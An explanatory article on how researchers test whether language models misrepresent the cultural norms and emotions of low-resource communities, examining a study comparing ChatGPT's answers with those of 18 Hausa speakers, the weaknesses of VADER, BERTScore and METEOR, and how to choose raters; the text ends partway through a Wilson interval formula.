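# Testing whether language models misrepresent the culture and emotions of low-resource language communities

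## What cultural and emotional misrepresentation is

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write fluently about a community even when its members wrote very little of the models' training text. Cultural and emotional misrepresentation is output that attributes norms, practices or feelings to a community whose members do not recognise them as their own. Researchers detect it mainly by comparing a model's text with what native speakers say, or by asking native speakers to judge the model's text.

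One example concerns Hausa, a language spoken in Nigeria, Niger and neighbouring countries. In *Are Generative Language Models Multicultural?*, Ahmad, Dudy and colleagues (2024) told ChatGPT that it lived in Northern Nigeria and asked how it would feel if a student called it by its first name. ChatGPT answered that it would feel a bit surprised "but might appreciate the informality", since the student perhaps saw the relationship as casual. Ahmad and colleagues comment that calling a teacher by first name is very disrespectful in Hausa culture, even in an informal setting.

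According to Why African Languages' *Expressing endearment and avoidance in Hausa* (2019), Hausa speakers do not say the names of their parents, in-laws and other senior relatives, and a child with one of those names may be called *Bàaba*, "father", instead. Schoolteachers have the title *Malam*, which was once reserved for Islamic scholars and which, the writer Galadima notes, confers authority in a classroom. A student who uses a teacher's first name instead drops both the title and the authority it confers.

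ChatGPT's answer therefore misses a cultural norm, which is a community's shared expectation about what people should do, say or feel in a situation. It also has the wrong emotional tone, meaning the emotions a text expresses and how strongly and openly it expresses them. Many teachers elsewhere could sincerely give the same answer, so the mistake is hard to spot for anyone who does not know the community.

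### Low-resource does not mean small

A low-resource language is one with little digital text and few tools for training and testing models, regardless of how many people speak it. *NaijaNLP* (2025), a survey of Nigerian languages, reports that the term has no universal definition, but classifies over 90% of the world's 7,170 languages as low-resource. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a review of 150 papers, found that the label can refer to four aspects of "resourcedness" and recommends that researchers name the resource they mean.

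Hausa shows that the number of speakers is a poor guide to how well-resourced a language is. Ahmad and colleagues estimate that it has 100 to 150 million speakers, while *A Survey of Text and Speech Resources for Hausa and Fongbe* (Adjovi, Olufemi and colleagues, 2026) puts the number at 80 to 100 million. The survey's summary count, which leaves out the largest web collections, includes about 7 million words of Hausa text, or less than a tenth of a word per speaker. Fongbe, with about 2 million speakers in Benin, has some 170,000 words, mostly from religious material whose publisher forbids its use for training models. Hausa has roughly 40 times as much text as Fongbe, but about the same amount per speaker. The survey calls Hausa "mid-resource", which is fair in comparison with Fongbe, because test datasets for sentiment, emotion and reasoning include Hausa but not Fongbe.

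Some small languages have as many models as much larger ones. Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, counted the models available for each language on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing them. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, had as many as Igbo, with about 31 million. Nigerian Pidgin had 10 models for about 85 million speakers. Among languages with at least one model, the number of speakers accounted for only about 30% of the variation in the number of models, with both on a logarithmic scale. A model on the platform is evidence of effort for that language, as Occhini and colleagues point out, but not evidence that the model works well.

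The web is just as lopsided. English was the language of 49.5% of websites in September 2026, followed by Spanish at 6.0% and German at 5.9%, according to W3Techs' *Percentages of websites using various content languages broken down by web servers* (2026). W3Techs' *Usage of Hausa as content language broken down by top level domains* (2026) put Hausa at less than 0.1% in August 2026, though Hausa speakers are about 1% of the world's people. These figures count websites rather than words, and cover only sites whose language W3Techs knows.

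Collections of training text are similarly uneven. In *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) examined FineWeb2, a widely used collection of web text in many languages. Russian makes up 13.3% of its non-English documents, while all African languages together make up less than 0.5%. On Wikipedia, 53 of the 341 active language editions are in African languages, but they hold under 5% of the articles. Egyptian Arabic has far more of these articles than any other African language in the count.

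The gap is also growing. Occhini and colleagues found that English gained up to 50,000 new models in a year, while languages at the bottom of the ranking gained about four.

### How emotion differs between cultures

Emotional norms are harder to state than rules about names, because people seldom spell them out. Psychologists find that people everywhere have much the same potential for emotion but differ in how often and how intensely they feel particular emotions. *Cultural regulation of emotion* (De Leersnyder, Boiger and Mesquita, 2013) explains these differences by the kinds of relationship that a culture values.

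People's emotions depend much on how they interpret an event, which psychologists call appraisal. De Leersnyder and colleagues take an example from the anthropologist Jean Briggs, who lived with the Utku Inuit of the Arctic and rarely saw an adult express anger. The Utku did get angry at their dogs, and eventually at Briggs, who had violated their principles of harmony. But they avoided frustrating one another and were very slow to see someone else's behaviour as frustrating. Children learn such appraisals early. One researcher observed that Taiwanese parents drew their two-and-a-half-year-olds into talk about shame about three times an hour, mostly playfully. Parents in poor neighbourhoods of Baltimore rarely acknowledged their children's misdeeds, and when they did, they made light of them to toughen the child. Similarly, a student's use of a first name can seem friendly in one place and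 insulting in another, and so lead to different emotions.

Cultures also differ in how openly people show what they feel. In a well-known experiment, Japanese students watching a disturbing film showed fewer negative emotions than European Americans when another person was in the room, but not when they watched alone. Psychologists attribute this to display rules, the conventions about which emotions one may show to whom. De Leersnyder and colleagues accept that such rules exist but doubt that they explain most of the variation. They argue that much of culture's influence comes before people express an emotion, because culture steers them towards some situations and some interpretations of those situations. If they are right, a model has to start from the right emotion to pass for a member of a community, and toning down its language is not enough.

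The psychologist Jeanne Tsai distinguishes ideal affect, the emotions people want to feel, from actual affect, the emotions they do feel. In *A meta-analytic review of cultural variation in affect valuation*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues pooled 124 data sets with over 31,000 participants and found that cultures differ more in ideal affect than in actual affect. For instance, European Americans value excitement and other high-energy pleasant states more than East Asians do. Most of these differences lasted over time, but European Americans came to value calm states more than they once had, and East Asian groups differed among themselves. A description of the emotions a community values can therefore be too broad or become outdated.

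One further distinction helps in reading a model's answers. Socially engaging emotions, such as friendly feelings and guilt, bind a person to others. Socially disengaging emotions, such as pride and anger, set a person apart. The division cuts across the more familiar one between pleasant and unpleasant:

| | Engaging | Disengaging |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | friendliness, closeness | pride |
| Unpleasant | shame, guilt | anger, irritation |

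Shinobu Kitayama and colleagues, in *Cultural affordances and emotional experience* (2006), asked people in Japan and the United States about engaging and disengaging emotions across many social situations. The Japanese participants reported more intense engaging emotions, and the Americans more intense disengaging ones. De Leersnyder and colleagues add that people reported the highest wellbeing when their emotions fitted the local pattern, which was pride and anger for Americans and friendliness and shame for Japanese. A program that sorts text only into positive and negative would label both shame and anger as negative and miss this difference.

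The Hausa word *kunya* seems to name an engaging emotion. UCLA's *Watch what hand you eat with!*, a teaching page on Hausa customs, explains it as a mixture of embarrassment, shame, modesty and deference. In-laws feel it towards each other. A son-in-law, for example, kneels to greet his father-in-law and does not call him by name. A boy also feels *kunya* when his father catches him eating with his left hand. The writer Elnathan John describes how it appears on the face before anyone speaks, in dropped eyes and a tightened mouth. These examples don't mean that Hausa emotion matches the Japanese pattern. Most of the psychological evidence above compares North Americans with East Asians, so it can suggest what kinds of difference to look for, but evidence of what Hausa speakers feel has to come from Hausa speakers.

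### Telling misrepresentation from other mistakes

A test should distinguish cultural and emotional misrepresentation from other faults in a model's text. "I would felt surprised" is a grammar mistake, unrelated to anyone's customs. "Most Hausa speakers live in East Africa" is a factual mistake that anyone can correct with a reference book. There is often no such book for checking claims about a community's norms and feelings.

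Stereotypes are harder to separate from misrepresentation. "Every Hausa son-in-law kneels to greet his wife's father" takes a custom that UCLA describes and applies it to every man, family and generation. Speakers may well recognise the custom but object to "every". If they reject the description as a whole, the stereotype is also a misrepresentation. But a model can misrepresent a community without stereotyping it, by giving its members the manners of another culture, as in the answer about the first name.

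A sentence can be fluent and true and still have the wrong tone. Ahmad and colleagues asked ChatGPT how it would feel if its son-in-law greeted it with a handshake. It answered that it would feel surprised but understanding, because "cultural norms and personal preferences can differ in greetings". That is fluent and true, but a father-in-law who expects his daughter's husband to kneel is unlikely to respond with such a general remark. It sounds more like something a tactful visitor would say.

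The way researchers ask a question can also change the emotional tone of the answer. In *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*, Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 how it would feel about confronting a friend in the friend's home. When they asked in English and added a context line, a sentence that names the community (here "You live in Japan"), GPT-4 answered that it would feel nervous and anxious but determined to resolve any issues. When they removed the context line and changed the prompt language to Japanese, it answered that facing off against a friend would be "fun and exciting" and good for the friendship, which they marked as culturally inappropriate. The translation may partly explain this answer, which reads as if the question were about a contest. Even so, Japanese is a high-resource language, so plentiful text does not by itself prevent such answers.

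Translation also causes less obvious problems, because a phrase can be translated correctly and still not be what a native speaker would say. "I feel frustrated" has a direct equivalent in Chinese, but Havaldar and colleagues note that a Chinese speaker in the same situation may well choose a different phrase.

### Where the failure matters

The risk is clearest in emotional support, where people tell a model about their distress and may act on its reply. Liu, Arnaout and colleagues (2026) warn in *Tailored Emotional LLM-Supporter* that advice to cut ties with family for personal happiness can seem offensive or immoral where family duty is highly valued. A blunt suggestion to seek therapy may deepen a person's shame where mental illness is stigmatized.

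One collected post came from a 17-year-old in Sudan who had trouble with anger, had ruled out therapy because of stigma, and was thinking of taking up boxing. A model with no cultural guidance warmly praised him for finding something that helped. With guidance, the reply acknowledged that Arab cultures expect men to be stoic and suggested talking to a trusted relative or friend. The second reply is probably more useful to him, but it also applies a general claim about Arab men to a boy who had said nothing about stoicism.

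Misrepresentation is also a concern in teaching. Information-technology workers and teachers account for nearly three-quarters of all AI use in middle-income countries, according to *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026). If a teacher asks for a short classroom dialogue and the model has pupils call their teacher by first name where that is rude, the dialogue sets an example of bad manners. Low use limits the damage for now. In most countries of sub-Saharan Africa, fewer than 10% of working-age people use AI. But Occhini and colleagues cite a UNESCO figure that 40% of the world's people have no access to education in a language they speak or understand, and a fluent model would be especially attractive to them.

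### Two kinds of test

Researchers look for misrepresentation with two kinds of test. In an answer comparison, speakers and the model answer the same questions, and researchers compare their answers. In an output rating, speakers read what the model wrote and score it, accept or reject it, or mark the parts that are wrong. The two tests can give different results because a speaker may accept a sentence they would never have written, and a model's answer may differ from those of the speakers in the study but match one their neighbours would give. Speakers also disagree among themselves, so a model's score means little without a human baseline, which is the score that speakers' own answers get under the same test. To reduce the need for human raters, some researchers use an automatic judge, a language model that scores another model's outputs, but the judge may have no better information about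 the community than the model it scores. Ahmad and colleagues ran both kinds of test with the same 18 Hausa speakers and the same questions.

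## One comparison from start to finish: ChatGPT and 18 Hausa speakers

The Hausa study is small enough to check by hand. Ahmad and colleagues presented it at a workshop in Bangkok in August 2024. They never name the version of ChatGPT they tested, but newer models have since replaced it, so the scores describe an early system. The measurement problems are still relevant, and how much of the result one should believe depends on them.

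### Questions, answers and ratings

Nearly all of the 37 questions describe an everyday situation and ask how the person would feel in it. Eighteen came from the earlier study by Havaldar and colleagues. Ahmad and colleagues based the other 19 on literature about African cultures and emotions, and an expert in Hausa psycholinguistics checked them. The situations include a customer who wants a discount, a relative who turns up unannounced, a lover's kiss in public and a terrible result on a class test.

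Ahmad and colleagues gave ChatGPT the same instructions before every question. They told it that it was "a helpful chatbot" and should answer "like you are a human capable of feelings and emotions". They then added the context "You live in Northern Nigeria" and told it to reply in a single sentence beginning "I would feel...". They describe this as an instruction to answer as a Hausa speaker, but it does not contain the word Hausa. Northern Nigeria is home to many other peoples, so ChatGPT could have followed the instructions and still given an answer more typical of one of them.

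ChatGPT answered each question once, and its answers tended to be polite and balanced. It wrote that it would feel "a bit puzzled but adaptable" if someone served it food without a spoon. It wrote that it would feel "a mix of emotions" about moving aged parents to a nursing home, including concern for their well-being.

The 18 participants were native speakers living in Nigeria who identified as Hausa. They first wrote their own answers to all 37 questions, using at least five words for each. Then they saw each question with ChatGPT's answer and rated that answer from 1 (a native speaker was unlikely to say it) to 5 (it was what they would expect). Having them write first was sensible because they might have borrowed from ChatGPT's answers if they had already read them. If everyone completed the questionnaire, the study produced 666 human answers and 666 ratings, but only 37 answers from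 ChatGPT.

However, the speakers and ChatGPT wrote under different rules. ChatGPT had to produce one sentence with a fixed opening, and the five examples that Ahmad and colleagues print are 18 to 32 words long. The speakers had no fixed opening and could stop after five words. They may have written much more, but the paper does not report the length of their answers, and length affects every automatic measure.

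### Sorting the answers by feeling

Ahmad and colleagues ran both sets of answers through a sentiment classifier, a program that labels the feeling in a text, in this case as positive, negative, neutral or "compound". It labeled most of ChatGPT's answers neutral and the rest compound, while the speakers' answers also included positive and negative ones. Ahmad and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT writes plainer and more neutral text than people do.

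The paper does not define "compound" or name its classifier, but its four labels match the four numbers that VADER, a widely used free program, returns for every text. According to vaderSentiment's *About the Scoring*, part of the program's documentation, three of these numbers are the proportions of the text that are positive, negative and neutral. The fourth, the compound score, summarizes the whole text on a scale from -1 to +1. In VADER, then, "compound" is an overall score and not a class of emotion such as mixed feelings, as the word might suggest. Researchers who want a label usually derive it from this score, calling a text positive at 0.05 or above, negative at -0.05 or below, and neutral in between.

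If the program was VADER, how could "compound" have become a label? The likeliest explanation is that each answer was given the name of whichever number was largest. This is a guess, but the sample outputs in vaderSentiment's *Python Code Example* show what such a rule would do:

| Sentence | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Compound | Name of largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VADER is smart, handsome, and funny. | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.83 | compound |
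| The book was good. | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.44 | neutral |
| Today SUX! | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.00 | -0.55 | negative |

The documentation has 14 such sentences. Seven have a compound score above 0.5, so they count as positive under the usual rule. None would count as positive under the largest-number rule.

Sentence length makes this worse, for a reason that is visible in the program's formulas, which Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, set out in full. VADER has a list of words with a score for the feeling each one expresses. It adds up the scores in a text, after some adjustments for words such as "very" and "not", and converts the sum *s* into the compound score:

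$$\text{compound} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + 15}}$$

A word outside the list adds nothing to *s*, so it doesn't change the compound score, but it increases the neutral proportion. For example, the sample output for "The book was good" implies that "good" has a score of 1.9, which gives "I would feel good" a compound score of 0.44. For the proportions, VADER adds 1 to the 1.9 and counts each neutral word as 1. It skips one-letter words such as "I", so the neutral words are "would" and "feel". The positive proportion is therefore 2.9 / 4.9, or 0.59. That is the largest number, so the label would be "positive".

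If "good" appears in a longer sentence with 20 neutral words, the compound score is still 0.44, but the positive proportion drops to 0.13 and the neutral proportion rises to 0.87, so the label changes to "neutral". If the long sentence has several pleasant words, the compound score can exceed the neutral proportion, and the label becomes "compound". A long negative sentence has a compound score below zero, so it would normally be labelled "neutral".

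So under this rule, a sentence as long as ChatGPT's could hardly be labelled positive or negative, whatever it expressed, while a five-word answer easily could. Ahmad and colleagues report this pattern, and one of their examples also fits the explanation. Asked about eating at a restaurant instead of cooking at home, ChatGPT said it would feel "excited" and mentioned enjoying the meal and appreciating the convenience. The answer expresses no mixed feelings, and most readers would call it positive, yet the study found no positive answers from ChatGPT.

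Ahmad and colleagues worry instead that the classifier wasn't trained on the English that Hausa speakers write. They argue that the comparison is still useful because they applied the same tool to both sets of answers, but unfamiliar English would cause errors mainly in the speakers' answers. Agbeleoba found some evidence of this problem in *Cultural Identity and Technological Representation in Nigerian News Casting*. GPT-4 was less confident about the sentiment of news texts in Nigerian English than of the same texts in standard English, though the test used only four pairs of texts. But VADER treats expressions it has no score for as neutral, which would make the speakers look less emotional than they were. Dialect therefore seems unlikely to explain the result, and length is a more likely explanation.

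ChatGPT's tone may have been flat, since most people don't talk about a missing spoon in words like "a bit puzzled but adaptable." But the classifier's labels are poor evidence of a flat tone.

### Comparing meanings with BERTScore

Ahmad and colleagues also measured how similar ChatGPT's answers were to the speakers' answers. They borrowed two measures that machine translation researchers use to compare a program's translation with a human one. With each measure, they compared every ChatGPT answer with all 18 human answers to the same question and recorded the median score.

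The newer measure is BERTScore. As Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, describe it, a language model first turns each word of both sentences into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector depends on the rest of the sentence as well as the word, so "bank" gets different numbers beside "river" and beside "loan". The program then compares every word in one sentence with every word in the other by taking the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. Each word keeps only its best match, and the program averages these:

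$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ \max_{j}\ \cos(s_i, c_j)$$

Here $m$ is the number of words in the speaker's answer, $s_i$ is the vector of its $i$-th word, and $c_j$ is the vector of the $j$-th word in ChatGPT's answer. This average is the recall, $R$. The precision, $P$, is the same kind of average taken over ChatGPT's words instead, and the final score is $2PR/(P+R)$.

Unlike measures that count shared words, BERTScore can recognise a paraphrase. Zhang and colleagues give the example of "people like foreign cars". Older measures rate "people like visiting places abroad" as closer to it than "consumers prefer imported cars", because the first repeats more of its words, even though the meaning is different. BERTScore's average scores for whole translation systems also correlated above 0.96 with human ratings in 12 of 14 translation directions.

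It is much less sensitive to a reversal of feeling. *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (Saadany, Orăsan and colleagues, 2021) discusses an Arabic tweet that means "What is this amount of happiness, I don't understand!" Twitter's translation tool translated "happiness" as "anger".

Each sentence has nine words, and eight of them are the same. If the shared words matched perfectly and the match between "anger" and "happiness" scored zero, the average would be 8/9, or 0.89, so reversing the emotion would lower the score by only 0.11. In practice the two words do not score zero, because opposites appear in the same kinds of sentence and so have similar vectors. The actual BERTScore was 0.85, a little below 0.89, because changing one word also shifts the vectors of the words around it, so the shared words no longer match perfectly.

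Saadany and Orăsan (2021) found the same weakness in a larger experiment, reported in *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore*. They changed one word in each of 100 restaurant reviews, either harmlessly or to reverse the feeling. In one review, the harmless change turned "thin crusted pizza" into "thin layer pizza" and scored 0.90, while changing the pizza from "the best" to "the worst" scored 0.86. Across all the reviews, the average scores for the two kinds of change differed by at most 3 points out of 100 on BERTScore and the two other measures they tried.

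There is a further problem with calling a BERTScore "high", which is that unrelated sentences also score high. Zhang and colleagues noticed that scores fall within a narrow range. They suggested rescaling them so that zero is the average score for random pairs of sentences, using a million pairs for each language and model:

$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{\text{score} - b}{1 - b}$$

where $b$ is the average for random pairs. The software's documentation, PyPI's *BERTScore*, has an English example in which rescaling lowers a score from 0.959 to 0.759. Solving for $b$ gives about 0.83. With the default English model, then, two sentences that have nothing to do with each other can be expected to score around 0.83.

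Ahmad and colleagues report "very strong semantic similarities" between ChatGPT's answers and the speakers', but they don't say which model they used or whether they rescaled the BERTScore results. If they used the default settings, a score in the high 0.80s would show little more than that both answers were English sentences on the same topic. They note that BERTScore may miss similarities or differences because it was not trained on the Hausa variety of English.

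### Comparing words with METEOR

The other measure, METEOR, compares words directly. Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, designed it to pair up the words of two sentences in stages. The program first pairs identical words, then words with the same stem, such as "computer" and "computers", and finally synonyms. Precision $P$ is the share of the program's words that have a partner, and recall $R$ is the share of the human's words that do. METEOR combines them in a way that gives recall most of the weight, then subtracts a penalty for broken word order:

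$$\text{score} = \frac{10PR}{R + 9P}\left(1 - 0.5\left(\frac{\text{chunks}}{\text{matches}}\right)^3\right)$$

A chunk is a run of matched words that are next to each other in both sentences. In Banerjee and Lavie's example, a program wrote "the president spoke to the audience" and the human translator wrote "the president then spoke to the audience". All six of the program's words match, so $P$ is 1, and six of the human's seven match, so $R$ is 0.86. The first part of the formula gives 0.87. The missing "then" splits the match into two chunks, which lowers the score by 2%, to 0.85. Later versions weight words differently, so scores from different versions are not comparable.

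The formula gives odd results on ChatGPT's answers. Suppose ChatGPT writes 25 words and a speaker writes "I would feel very angry". If they share only the words "I would feel", $P$ is 3/25, $R$ is 3/5, and the score is 0.42. Another speaker is just as angry but writes "This is disrespectful to me". If that answer shares one word or none with ChatGPT's, it scores below 0.1. The difference comes entirely from "I would feel", the opening ChatGPT had been told to use.

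METEOR can also give a higher score to sentences with opposite emotions than to sentences with the same emotion. Saadany and colleagues got 0.46 for two sentences about sunshine, one with "what a happy day" and the other with "what a cheerful day". They got 0.48 for a pair in which one person felt "so happy today" and the other "so sad today". METEOR's list of synonyms does not pair "happy" with "cheerful", so the metric counts them as no more alike than "happy" and "sad".

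To see how much this matters in general, they collected 400 translated tweets, 300 of which got the feeling wrong, and asked native speakers to score how well each translation conveyed the feeling of the original. No measure they tried correlated above 0.39 with those scores, although METEOR and BERTScore did better than BLEU, the most common measure in machine translation. Banerjee and Lavie found that METEOR's correlation with human judgments was 0.96 for whole translation systems but only about 0.33 to 0.35 for individual sentences.

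In the Hausa study, METEOR scores were lower than BERTScores. Ahmad and colleagues took this to mean that ChatGPT's answers were close to the speakers' in meaning but perhaps not in choice of words. The gap doesn't support that, because the two measures use different scales. Even two people who agree completely will usually word an answer differently, so we should expect low METEOR scores between them. Ahmad and colleagues recognise part of this, noting that translation measures are designed for texts that should resemble each other, while answers to open questions vary a great deal.

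The comparison lacks a human baseline. The existing data could have provided one, since 18 answers to a question make 153 pairs of speakers. If two typical speakers scored 0.20 on METEOR when compared with each other, a score of 0.20 for ChatGPT would mean that its words were about as close to theirs as another Hausa speaker's. The same score would be a real sign of difference if the speakers typically scored 0.50 with each other.

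### What the speakers made of the answers

The ratings don't depend on this software and are the most informative part of the study. Ahmad and colleagues counted ratings of 4 and 5 as "likely", 1 and 2 as "unlikely" and 3 as undecided. On average, 8.2 of the 18 speakers found an answer likely and about 5.2 found it unlikely (a caption in the paper has 5.3), which leaves about 4.6 undecided.

So the speakers accepted ChatGPT's answers more often than they rejected them, but fewer than half accepted a typical answer. That would be a poor result if 16 of the 18 usually accepted an answer written by another Hausa speaker, but not if only nine did. Nobody rated the speakers' own answers, so here too there is no human baseline. With only 18 raters, another group could also have given noticeably different averages, and the paper does not report how much the raters agreed with one another.

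The results for single questions are clearer. Ahmad and colleagues write that "more than 68%" of participants found ChatGPT's excitement about restaurants culturally inappropriate. Twelve of the 18 participants would be 67%, so at least 13 (72%) found it inappropriate. They also report that "less than 2%" agreed with the answer to a question about a ward (a young person in one's care) moving out at 18. One person would be 5.6%, so nobody agreed. Rejection this strong is hard to attribute to chance or a few strict raters, even without a baseline.

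The reason speakers rejected an answer is harder to determine, because Ahmad and colleagues describe the rating in several ways: as agreement with the cultural representation and emotional content, as how likely a native speaker would be to say the sentence, and as how much it sounds like a Hausa speaker. A person could accept the feeling in "I would feel open to discussing the request for a discount" and still rate the sentence 2 because no trader they know talks like that.

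A newer study of another Nigerian language shows how much a single rating can hide. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), people scored answers from eight models on four qualities, each from 0 to 2. GPT-4o mini averaged 2.00 on one of them, apparently language quality, and 0.06 on two others. Its total of about 3 out of 8 would wrongly suggest that it was mediocre on all four.

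### English sentences about Hausa people

The questions and ChatGPT's answers were in English, and Ahmad and colleagues refer to the speakers' answers as a Hausa variety of English. The study therefore mainly tests how ChatGPT portrays Hausa people to people reading English, which is worth testing because many Nigerians use English at school and at work. But ChatGPT never had to write in Hausa, so the study provides little evidence about Ahmad and colleagues' suggestion that ChatGPT may be unable to produce Hausa idioms and dialects.

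The survey *HausaNLP* (2025) discusses language models in general and cites the study as evidence that their outputs differ from native speakers' answers in cultural nuance and emotional tone. It adds that such biases can make outputs fall short of the "cultural and linguistic expectations" of Hausa speakers. The study tested one version of ChatGPT, which answered in English, so it is weak evidence for such a broad claim and no evidence for the part about linguistic expectations.

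Text in Hausa can go wrong in ways that English text cannot. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) includes criteria for an automatic judge of Hausa answers. Under these criteria, an answer should use a greeting such as *Sannu* where a speaker would expect one, match the user's level of formality, and avoid phrases translated directly from English that no native speaker would use. A model could describe a respectful greeting well in English and still fail to produce one in Hausa.

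### What to keep and what to change

The study showed that native speakers could find specific faults in fluent, friendly answers, and that on some questions they agreed almost completely about those faults. Even so, more of ChatGPT's ratings were favourable than unfavourable. The study did not establish that ChatGPT's answers were emotionally flatter than the speakers' answers, or that the two were close in meaning.

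A repeat of the study should keep the open questions and still have people write their own answers before rating ChatGPT's. Collecting answers and ratings from the same people lets researchers check whether someone who rejected ChatGPT's answer had written something similar.

The most useful change would be to have people also rate answers from other speakers, without telling them who or what wrote each answer. This would supply the missing baseline. For a fair comparison, the speakers and ChatGPT would have to follow the same rules, either writing one sentence with the same opening or having the freedom the speakers had. Otherwise raters could recognize ChatGPT's answers by their length and style.

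ChatGPT should also answer each question many times. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that it would have been better to compare the speakers with a range of ChatGPT answers. A model's answers can vary between attempts, so a single attempt can't show whether the excitement about restaurants was typical. Eighteen attempts per question would match the number of speakers.

Rating the norm, the feeling and the wording separately would show what was wrong with a rejected answer. The context line should name the Hausa, and half of the test could be in Hausa. Researchers would then need to replace or at least check the text measures, since METEOR had its full set of tools for only five languages when Zhang and colleagues reviewed it. Researchers should also report the version of the model and the name, version and settings of any software they use.

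All this would make the questionnaire longer. Each participant already had 74 items to complete, and rating one other speaker's answer per question would bring that to 111. Separate ratings for norm, feeling and wording would add even more, so a repeat of the study would probably need fewer questions or a second group to do the rating.

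## Choosing the speakers

Hausa speakers live in Nigeria, Niger, Ghana, Cameroon and Benin, but all 18 participants in the study by Ahmad and colleagues lived in Nigeria. Their ratings are good evidence of what those 18 people thought, but how far the result extends to other Hausa speakers depends on how many participants the researchers had and how they chose them.

### Language and culture do not coincide

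People can share a language without sharing a culture. Britain colonised Nigeria and France colonised Niger, so Hausa-speaking teachers in the two countries may well expect different classroom manners. Such differences also exist within one city. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) note in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, a study of tweets from Los Angeles, that White Americans may take "You're a fool" as an insult, while in African American communities it is often banter.

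Speaking a language doesn't make someone a member of the community either. Many West Africans speak Hausa as a second language, so Ahmad and colleagues sensibly required participants to also identify as Hausa.

Researchers should define the community before they recruit anyone. Emigrants, for example, are often easy to reach online, but the norms they remember may be those of the place they left twenty years ago. They are better suited to testing a chatbot meant for Hausa families in London than one meant for schools in Kano.

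Results can also vary within a country. *TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) had Indian readers mark the mistakes in stories that models had set in the readers' own regions. Stories about places with under 100,000 people typically had one more mistake than stories about cities of over a million. In Denmark, *DAKULTUR* (Müller-Eberstein, Zhang and van der Goot, 2025) found that younger people and people from the capital region accepted models' answers slightly more often than others did. A sample of young city-dwellers, who are usually the easiest to recruit, could therefore make a model look better than it is.

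Religion affects which mistakes a reader notices. One participant in Bhagat and colleagues' study objected to a story in which stalls near the Golden Temple in Amritsar, the holiest site in Sikhism, sold chicken. A reader from another part of India might have seen nothing wrong.

### Lay speakers and experts

Ordinary speakers are the right people to ask how a trader would feel about a customer asking for a discount. A professor has no special authority over what traders expect and may even be a worse guide, because experts tend to know the traditional rule and may not notice that young people have dropped it.

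For questions about rituals and proverbs, an elder or a linguist who has studied the subject is a better source than a majority vote among native speakers who are guessing. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, for example, includes a question about how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five parts, and many native speakers may not know the answer. Expert linguists checked the language of every question in that paper, and native speakers checked whether each question was true to the culture.

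If the speakers could not agree on a question, the researchers changed or removed it. This gives a test clear right answers, but it also removes the norms that a community disagrees about. The test would not penalize a model for presenting one side of such a dispute as what all Igbo people think.

Bhagat and colleagues call all their readers "experts" because they lived in the region and spoke its language natively. The label is reasonable for judging details of everyday life, which outsiders can miss. At an earlier stage of the study, for example, a local pointed out that Bangalore's traffic makes an after-work stroll in Cubbon Park unlikely for someone who lives far away. But the readers were also practised annotators who had passed several rounds of language interviews, so they may have been stricter about wording than other local speakers.

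### Whom recent studies asked

The Indian study had the widest coverage. Its 108 readers came from 71 regions and worked in English and 13 Indian languages. The researchers hired them through AI4Bharat, a laboratory that develops AI for Indian languages. By contrast, *SPLIT* (Chorna, 2026) relied on one native speaker to rate 300 English and Ukrainian answers to people in distress, and the Igbo study relied on one linguist to score 1,415 answers.

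| Study | Who judged | Judges per answer | What the sample can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagat and colleagues | 108 residents of 71 Indian regions | 1 | Patterns across many regions and languages |
| Müller-Eberstein and colleagues | 63 Danes, found mainly through universities | 1, who also wrote the question | What these mostly educated Danes accept |
| Ahmad and colleagues | 18 Hausa speakers in Nigeria | 18 | Verdicts on single answers, if nearly unanimous |
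| Chorna | 1 native Ukrainian speaker | 1 | How one speaker compares the models |
| *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* | 1 Igbo linguist | 1 | How one expert compares the models |

Covering many regions can leave few readers for each one. The Indian study had 108 people in 71 regions, or about 1.5 per region, and only one person read each of its 540 stories. If a reader made ten complaints about a story set in a small town, the cause could be a bad story or a fussy reader. Such differences should largely even out over hundreds of stories, so the study can be used to compare models or groups of languages, but not to draw conclusions about a single town.

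The Danish sample is less varied than its size suggests. The capital region was overrepresented by 7%, parts of Jutland and southern Denmark were underrepresented by 4 to 12%, and nobody reported being under 20 or over 70. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed part of Danish culture by advertising at universities.

Studies with a single rater have a more basic problem, which collecting more answers cannot fix. The 1,415 Igbo answers show precisely how this linguist scores each model, but not how another would. For example, the linguist gave each answer the same score for accuracy and for richness of cultural detail. The researchers argue that the two go together, since detail built on a mistake isn't knowledge. They may be right, but a rater who treated the two scales as one would produce the same scores. The researchers accept that having no second rater "clouds"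 their conclusions about these two qualities in particular, and Chorna likewise expects that another annotator would partly disagree.

Speakers are likely to disagree with one another. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes three research assistants who differed substantially over which emotions a text expressed, even though all were native English speakers with similar training.

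### How many speakers are enough

Suppose that 8 of 18 Hausa speakers, or 44%, find an answer likely, which is close to the average for ChatGPT's answers. What share of all Hausa speakers would agree? The Wilson interval, a standard method that works well for small samples, gives a range:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

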